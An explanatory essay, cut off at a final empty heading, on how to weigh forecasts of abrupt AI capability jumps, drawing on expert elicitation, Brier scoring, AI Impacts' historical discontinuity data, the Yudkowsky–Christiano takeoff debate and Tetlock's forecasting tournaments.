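# Whose forecasts about abrupt AI capability jumps deserve more weight

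## Abrupt jumps, expert elicitation and the groups who forecast AI

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and how steadily. Some expect progress to follow existing trends, while others take seriously the chance of a jump, a single advance that moves a measure of progress far beyond its past trend. Governments, companies and safety researchers have to plan before anyone knows who is right, so they need a way to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, and their work led to expert elicitation, a set of formal procedures for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts, and combining them, when data are lacking.

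Forecasts can differ considerably depending on who is asked, as a small survey illustrates. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, to question 8 people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling both is a fourfold gain. To triple in speed, effective compute would have to grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would be a period of faster growth rather than a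 single jump, but it would put AI four years ahead of where the earlier rate would have taken it. The median estimate was 20% among the AI specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. If a planner averages 18% and 0.5% with equal weights, the result is about 9%. Giving the specialists nine times the weight of the superforecasters raises it to 16%, and the reverse lowers it to 2%, a sevenfold difference. METR treats the figures as only suggestive because there were 18 participants, some of whom seem to have read the definitions differently.

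Beliefs about how fast AI will progress also affect beliefs about how much harm it will do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, known as LEAP. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

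### Who makes the forecasts

Practitioners work on the technology they are forecasting, and outsiders do not. Within each camp, people know very different things.

AI researchers run the experiments, so they see early which methods are improving and which have stalled. But their forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

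Company leaders can see unreleased systems, so they usually learn of new abilities before outsiders do. They can also measure how much AI is already speeding up AI research, which Sarma and colleagues consider the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. But they have a financial and reputational stake in what people expect of their products. The RAND review recommends that forecasting institutions stay independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

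Superforecasters are practiced at turning scattered evidence into probabilities. They often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and look for obstacles outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster compared AI to a battery, saying that abilities charge up and then discharge more slowly because a product has to clear regulations city by city.

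Economists study how long new technologies take to affect the economy. Electric power raised productivity in American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, and an economist may know better than an engineer how such delays arise. Policy specialists may also know better what governments will permit, fund or forbid. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct, because one is forecasting an ability and the other its effect on the economy.

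Members of the public know their workplaces and what they would be willing to use or pay for, but they seldom know the technical record. Their forecasts still serve as a baseline. If a panel of specialists cannot beat them, its expertise is not improving its forecasts.

Career interests and favourite theories don't affect a statistical trend line itself, but somebody has to choose which line to use. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the two, and AI stayed on the faster line. A trend line also cannot predict a departure from itself, so its use for jumps is to measure how far an advance has exceeded the past trend.

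The newest candidates are AI systems that forecast. One leading system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters it for relevance, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning before it produces a final number. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, such systems may have an edge on questions that call for looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates.

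The experts in LEAP's second survey included many people who do not build AI. Of the 277 who responded, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were on the research staff of policy think tanks. Neither experts nor superforecasters always predict faster progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that experts tended to predict more progress where the two groups differed. By the following spring, superforecasters were predicting faster progress on at least one question, which asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

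### Probabilities, ranges and scores

A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that either happens by a stated date or does not. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. (These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each carrying a prize of a million dollars.)

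A forecast means little without the exact question the forecasters answered. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a survey question that asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. LEAP's report presented the answers as though experts had given the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25%, however likely they think rapid progress is.

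For quantities and dates, forecasters give a range. In risk analysis, they usually give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, as Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation*. The expert sees a 5% chance that the true value is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third, so the outer two enclose a 90% range. Some surveys use the 25th and 75th percentiles instead, which enclose only 50%. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the year in which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work at a tolerable cost. The median answers were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Those years assume that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall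 chance by 2050 is therefore nearer 40% (0.8 × 0.5) than 50%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a forecaster gives 20%, a fifth should happen. Colson and Cooke show how to check it with ranges. An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities should expect one true value to fall outside. If the ranges are honest and the quantities independent, the chance of *k* or more misses is

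P(misses ≥ *k*) = Σ C(10, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(10−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 10,

where C(10, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* items out of ten. Three or more misses have a probability of 0.07, four or more 0.01, and five or more 0.002. Three misses could be bad luck. Five almost certainly mean that the expert's ranges are too narrow.

Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but biased in some areas. The EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Calibration also doesn't measure knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide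 which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score penalises that kind of vagueness as well as overconfidence. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and square the difference. Then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Take the two medians from the acceleration survey. If the acceleration happens, the 20% forecast scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 and the 8% forecast scores 0.85. If it does not, they score 0.04 and 0.006. Now imagine ten questions of the same kind, with one forecaster answering 20% to all of them and another 8%:

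| Events that happen, out of ten | Score at 20% | Score at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.174 |

The lines cross at 14%, midway between the two forecasts. The bolder forecaster has the better expected score if the true rate is above 14%, and the more cautious one does if it is below. If an event has a true chance *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term depends only on the question, and the second vanishes when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters can do no better than to state what they believe. Because the first term varies between questions, scores should be compared only on the same or similarly hard questions. ForecastBench, a standing test of AI forecasters, provides one such comparison. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported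 a score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) put superforecasters at 0.081. With rare events, luck can easily produce a gap of that size, as the table suggests, and telling two good forecasters apart takes many questions.

### Why nuclear regulators turned to expert judgment

Regulators in the 1970s had to judge the safety of nuclear reactors, but serious accidents were too rare to supply failure statistics. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made what Colson and Cooke call the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgment. It documented how it questioned its experts and opened the process to scientific review. The experts differed widely, which raised the questions of how to check such judgments and how to combine them. Both have occupied the field ever since. The methods later spread to volcanology, public health,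 ecology, aeronautics and investment banking.

An elicitation takes more work than a poll. The analysts define the target questions, which nobody can yet answer, then write a protocol and test it. They train the experts to express beliefs as probabilities, interview them, give them feedback and document the results. Some analysts also score each expert on seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Such checks are needed because, across 33 applications between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate.

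Expert elicitation best suits quantities that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, where tests on other organisms offer a starting point. It is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists can measure, and unsuitable for the behaviour of a god, on which no one has relevant expertise. Jumps in AI partly suit the method, because analysts can define them on a benchmark or another measure and years of related measurements exist. But jumps also depend on what companies invest in and what governments allow, and Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour.

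### Accuracy in general, about AI and about jumps

People arguing over which forecasters to trust often confuse three questions: who forecasts well in general, who forecasts AI well, and who forecasts jumps in AI well. A good record at one is only partial evidence of skill at the next.

General accuracy is the easiest to establish, because thousands of questions about elections, prices and conflicts resolve. Superforecasters earned their name by predicting such events accurately, and the best AI systems now do about as well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) treats it as an open problem how much accuracy AI forecasters lose on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if some other event occurred.

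Accuracy about AI needs to be tested separately, because two groups can be equally accurate across several subjects even if one is clearly better on AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a report on a 2022 contest that covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions. Looking only at AI over the 18 months to October 2026, Todd judges that superforecasters underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

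Accuracy about jumps is the hardest kind to observe. A forecaster who extends the recent trend will do well on most AI questions in most years but will be wrong when a jump occurs. Someone who predicts a jump every year will eventually be right, after a string of false alarms. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts necessarily lack a track record on artificial general intelligence, and that calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events.

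In September 2026, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, though formal validation could take several years. The median LEAP expert had given such an event a 10% chance by 2027. If the solution holds up, that forecast earns a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor. But events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance still happen one time in ten, so one result isn't enough to tell bad luck from bad judgment. The spread among the experts on the same question is more informative. For 2030, the top quarter gave at least a 50% chance and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

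## How a capability jump is defined and how often jumps happen

Scoring forecasts of jumps requires a rule for recognising a jump. The usual rule comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance beyond the trend, and measures its size as the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same improvement. It gives the example of computer chess, where the top rating on a Swedish list of programs rose in 2007 by as much as it would normally have risen in a little over five years.

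The calculation needs the last value, the new value, the time between them and a past rate:

size in years = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now at 800, it has gained 200 units in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. For a measure that grows exponentially, the same calculation works on logarithms. Estimating the past rate takes judgment, because someone has to decide whether the earlier points form a line, a curve or two separate periods.

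### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts studied the history of other technologies to find out how common jumps are. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship sizes to superconductors. It counts a jump of 10 to 100 years' worth of progress as moderate and a bigger one as large. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it.

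Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more and 15 had a large one. Many of these came from patchy data. Two cotton gins of the 18th century appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because few records of earlier gins survive. After setting such cases aside, AI Impacts judged that ten events had produced large and robust jumps:

| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
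|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2600 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
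| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had a large and robust jump at some point. That rate is too high for technology in general because of how the researchers chose the trends. They began with inventions that looked like jumps, some of them suggested by members of the public, and then searched for measures on which those inventions might stand out. They therefore treat the rate as a loose upper bound. However, they followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods that could raise the rate.

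The estimated probability of a jump in AI depends heavily on whether the study's results are applied per year or per data point. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies about a 1% chance of one in a single measure over ten years, and an 18% chance of at least one across twenty unrelated measures (1 − 0.999^200). But AI Impacts also reports that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. For an AI test with five new records a year, that rate implies about a 50% chance within ten years. The 1% figure is more believable for such a test, because historical records often came many years apart, which left more room for a big change between one and the next.

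Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. One was chess, from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won a 2012 contest and helped start the current AI boom. Its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two years of contest results.

### How the choice of measure creates or removes a jump

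Several of the ten large jumps shrink or disappear when measured differently. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But ship sizes may have followed a steeper curve, a hyperbola, which would put the ship only 11 or 13 years ahead.

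Jumps were most common on measures that people had little reason to maximise for their own sake. AI Impacts separated product features, such as the size of a ship, from performance measures closer to the purpose of the work, such as how much cotton a person could gin in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while the six performance measures averaged 0.3. With so few trends, the exact ratio means little, but the difference is a reason to be wary of a jump on one narrow AI test.

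Steady progress can also produce a jump when a measure has a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until one could cross without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. A forecaster could have seen this jump coming from the growing range of aeroplanes, but not from the Atlantic record alone.

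### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden and continuous progress

Progress can be extremely fast without a jump. If a measure rises by one unit in its first year and the gain doubles every year after that, it will have risen by 127 units after seven years, 120 years ahead of where its first-year rate would have put it. Yet the seventh year's gain is only twice the sixth's, so a forecaster who updated the trend every year would have been surprised by only one year of progress at the sixth year's rate. A change in the rate of progress can matter more than a jump. After the invention of the printing press, for example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43.

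The best-known dispute over which pattern AI will follow is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky expects a sudden leap, and bases this partly on human evolution. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans can do things chimpanzees cannot, such as travel to the Moon. On this view, a similarly modest change to the design of an AI system might also greatly increase what it can do.

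Yudkowsky's other main argument is that once AI does AI research, each improvement helps to find the next, as each splitting atom in a nuclear reactor can split others. If every improvement leads to *k* further improvements of the same size, the total, including the first, is 1/(1 − *k*) for *k* below 1. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something else limits it. A small increase in *k* near 1 could therefore greatly increase the total.

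Christiano argued for continuous acceleration in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that transforms the world, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system will already be very valuable, so companies will invest heavily in it and use up the easy improvements. Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even in a slow takeoff world output would grow faster than it ever has.

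AI Impacts mostly agrees with Christiano. It responds to the argument from evolution by saying that natural selection wasn't optimizing for scientific or engineering ability. Chimpanzees may be bad at technology because they were never selected for it, and humans may owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to better individual brains. It responds to the feedback argument by saying that self-reinforcing processes are common and rarely grow to dominate everything else. It adds that a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

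Others expect a jump because general intelligence may rest on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps. Another argument is that a developer could copy the first human-level system onto thousands of machines at once. But those machines would already be running software only slightly worse than that system, unless a jump had happened earlier for some other reason.

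The group answers arguments about thresholds with an economic one. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would rise smoothly even though bullet speed jumped. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, but they also show its limits. Their cost per unit of energy may have been unremarkable, but they changed the war because a single aircraft could destroy a city.

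Several of these replies depend on jumps being rare, and AI Impacts wrote them before finishing its historical study. It had then verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress and called the base rate "extremely low". The finished study lists ten large, robust events, which weakens those replies but does not affect the reply about evolution.

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano expect very fast progress eventually, so a steep line on a benchmark doesn't favour either of them. They disagree about what happens beforehand. Christiano expects weaker systems to earn a great deal of money first, rival companies to stay close in capability, and growth statistics to show the change coming. Yudkowsky thinks the economy could look fairly normal until shortly before the jump, and that one project could pull far ahead of the rest.

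Revenue is one of the few places to look so far for a difference between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later. Christiano's view predicts this sort of growth. Yudkowsky's view doesn't require it but is compatible with it, because the jump could still come later.

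### FrontierMath in log-odds

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, shows how much the scale matters. The best score was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and 24% afterwards. Epoch AI puts it at 40.7% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it had reached 94%.

Percentages are a poor guide to ability near the ends of the scale. If a model is already solving nearly everything, even a large improvement can add only a few points. Log-odds avoid this by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures:

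log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For a score of 2%, this is ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.9. A score of 50% gives 0.

| Time | Score | Log-odds | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | −3.9 | | |
| After o3 | 24% | −1.2 | 22 | 2.7 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 | 17 | 0.8 |
| September 2026 | 94% | +2.8 | 53 | 3.1 |

The rise in 2026 is more than twice as large as o3's in percentage points, but the two are similar in log-odds. The o3 rise came from one model, whereas the 2026 rise took nine months. The o3 rise is hard to express as years of progress because the test was only weeks old and had no past rate of progress to compare it with.

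The 2026 rise can be compared with two past rates, depending on where the trend starts, and it was well short of ten years ahead of either. If the trend starts after o3, log-odds grew by 0.8 in 2025. Extending that line gives a score of 55% in September 2026, and the actual score was a little over three years ahead of it. If the trend starts just before o3, log-odds grew by 3.5 in a year. Extending that line gives 91%, and the actual score was only about two months ahead.

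These figures also come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI ran its own evaluation of o3, possibly on a 180-problem set rather than the later set of 290, and perhaps with more computing power. The released version of o3 scored closer to 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Using that score would cut the rise in log-odds from 2.7 to 1.7.

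A larger change came in June 2026, when an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In the main set, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The 40.7% dates from before the update and the 94% from after it, so the corrections explain part of the rise, though probably only a small part. Even if the best model of 2025 would have scored 50% on the corrected problems, the rise in log-odds would be 2.8 instead of 3.1.

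### Was progress from 2024 to 2026 a jump?

No single test can show whether AI as a whole has jumped. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, which smooths out the oddities of each. In a trend analysis published in late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models had improved nearly twice as fast on this index since the spring of 2024 as before. Each year at double speed adds about one extra year of progress, so if the pace has held, AI is now between two and three years ahead of the older trend. Many models from several companies contributed to the speedup, so it is a change of rate rather than a jump.

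Mathematics is the strongest candidate for a real jump. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In August, METR's *Q* (2026) compared rates of discovery before and after January 2026 in several fields. AI had helped to solve three of the open problems on five well-known lists in mathematics. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

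Results in other fields varied widely. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. Reaching 39 would have taken about six years longer at the 2025 rate, though one year is little data for estimating a trend. METR saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including work on a chess engine and on methods for multiplying matrices, but it noted that AI companies may be keeping such discoveries secret.

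By December the evidence from mathematics was much stronger. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

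Under AI Impacts' definition, the size of this change depends on the past rate. Fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years is less than one a year, so 32 in six months puts mathematics at least 33 years ahead of that rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* suggests that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, although it warns of biases in the data. At that pace, solving 32 out of 100 would take about 56 years. Either figure would make 2026 a moderate jump. But if the baseline is the record year, with four solutions, 32 is only eight years of progress in half a year, less than the ten needed for a moderate jump.

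The definition also requires a single advance, and the case for that is weaker. Spread evenly, 32 solutions in six months would be about five a month, or roughly six years of progress at the old rate. October was probably well above that average. On October 6th, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of ordinary computing time on each result. Because OpenAI released so much work at once, the publication date is little evidence of how suddenly the ability arrived.

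One of those papers shows how a problem can look different on two measures. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that certain zeros of a function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a strip. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model ruled them out in a quarter of the strip, and the full proof followed six weeks later. Someone who recorded only whether the hypothesis was proved would see one sudden change in November. Someone who measured the width of the cleared region would also see an intermediate step, but AI Impacts' formula gives no size for that step because the width's earlier rate of growth was zero.

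Scores on tests of the underlying ability rose more gradually than the number of open problems solved. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems with known but short solutions, ran its third round in October. OpenAI's model solved seven of the ten problems and the best system solved nine, each two more than in the previous round. An open problem counts as solved only when a system can finish the proof, just as the transatlantic flight of 1919 counted only when it was completed. Many problems of similar difficulty can then be solved soon after the first. A forecaster who extrapolated from the past rate of famous solutions would have expected fewer than one in the second half of 2026.

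## Practitioners and outsiders in past technology forecasts

Researchers have been checking experts' forecasts outside AI for about fifty years. Their studies mostly concern politics, disease and the ordinary progress of technology, so they offer only indirect evidence about abrupt jumps. Few compare practitioners with outsiders. Several compare forecasting methods, and others only count how many predictions came true.

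### Political experts and the Good Judgment tournaments

The best-known study is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. It covered 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and experts divided ten points among the outcomes. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, but they barely beat the score they would have got by giving every outcome a one-third chance, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*.

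The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Tackling Tetlock*, admired Tetlock's project but thought it unfair to compare the experts with chance. Tetlock asked hard questions, so experts got no credit for easier ones they would have answered well. The random guesser also benefited from being given three sensible possibilities to choose from.

In Tetlock's study, the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists were other experts with doctorates, forecasting outside their own area. Arb, a research consultancy, noticed this while checking Tetlock's book for its review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The amateurs in the study were Berkeley undergraduates, who did much worse than the experts, although people often cite the study as evidence that amateurs forecast just as well. Some knowledge of politics clearly helped, but extra knowledge of one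 region added little.

The experts' style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock called those who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". When a prediction failed, foxes changed their views by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Foxes forecast better overall, and they did better inside their own field than outside it. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs did worse inside their own field.

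Tetlock also found that forecasters generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. LeCompte notes in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that specialists did this more than dilettantes. If technology specialists have the same habit, a planner should discount their predictions of jumps. But governments lose elections far more often than technologies jump in capability, so the size of the error may differ for technology forecasts.

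Tetlock's experts had no prizes to win and had been promised anonymity. From 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting contest between five research teams, which Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes the project's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers and the second with 1,648. The two years covered 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, the 60 original superforecasters, into five teams of 12.

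The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The project summed the squared errors across all possible outcomes, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the earlier formula.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
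| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone were in the last week. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock similarly said that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 80 days ahead. The tournament did not test forecasts much more than 400 days ahead, whereas many AI forecasts look five or ten years ahead.

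The superforecasters' scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been only luck, so much of their advantage must have been skill. The source of that skill is less certain. Mellers and colleagues credited teamwork and a 45-minute course in probability, among other things, but *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a reanalysis, reached different conclusions after controlling for other influences on the scores.

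AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that superforecasters, the project's best forecasters, knew more about politics than the other volunteers, who were already well above average. The project compared superforecasters with other volunteers rather than with specialists on each question, so its results don't show whether they forecast better than experts.

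### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The claim that the tournament's top forecasters outperformed intelligence analysts comes largely from a November 2013 Washington Post article by David Ignatius. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, he wrote that these forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts, who could read intercepts and other secret data.

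The study people usually cite for the figure appeared later. In it, Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded shares that paid out if an event happened. The share price served as the group's probability. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, replying on behalf of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's score was 34.7% lower over 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared.

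Arb objects that the two sides combined their forecasts in different ways. The analysts' probability was a market price, while the project used a formula that gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%. When Goldstein's team compared the analysts' market with a market of the project's volunteers, the two did about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

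The formula could therefore account for most of the gap. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that such methods made the project's forecasts 35% more accurate than plain averaging. Nobody knows how well the analysts would have scored with the same formula applied to their forecasts.

The comparison also wasn't between superforecasters and experts. The formula drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, and Good Judgment has confirmed that no group in the study consisted only of superforecasters. The analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the rouble.

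Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler compare superforecasters with analysts indirectly. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters traded in their own market and did about as well as the formula, which had beaten the analysts' market a year earlier. This suggests superforecasters might have beaten the analysts too, but the two results come from different sets of questions.

Comparing a market with analysts' usual written work is harder still. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts turn the wording of 41 intelligence reports by other analysts into probabilities. The market was significantly more accurate than the reports. But the five analysts had also made their own forecasts, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found that the accuracy of an analyst's own forecasts almost perfectly predicted the accuracy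 of the probabilities that analyst drew from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98. The study may therefore have mostly measured how well the five analysts forecast.

Arb found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%, so a planner has little reason to discount experts' forecasts by 30%. The method used to combine forecasts may affect accuracy more than the choice between the two groups.

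### Retrospectives on technology forecasts

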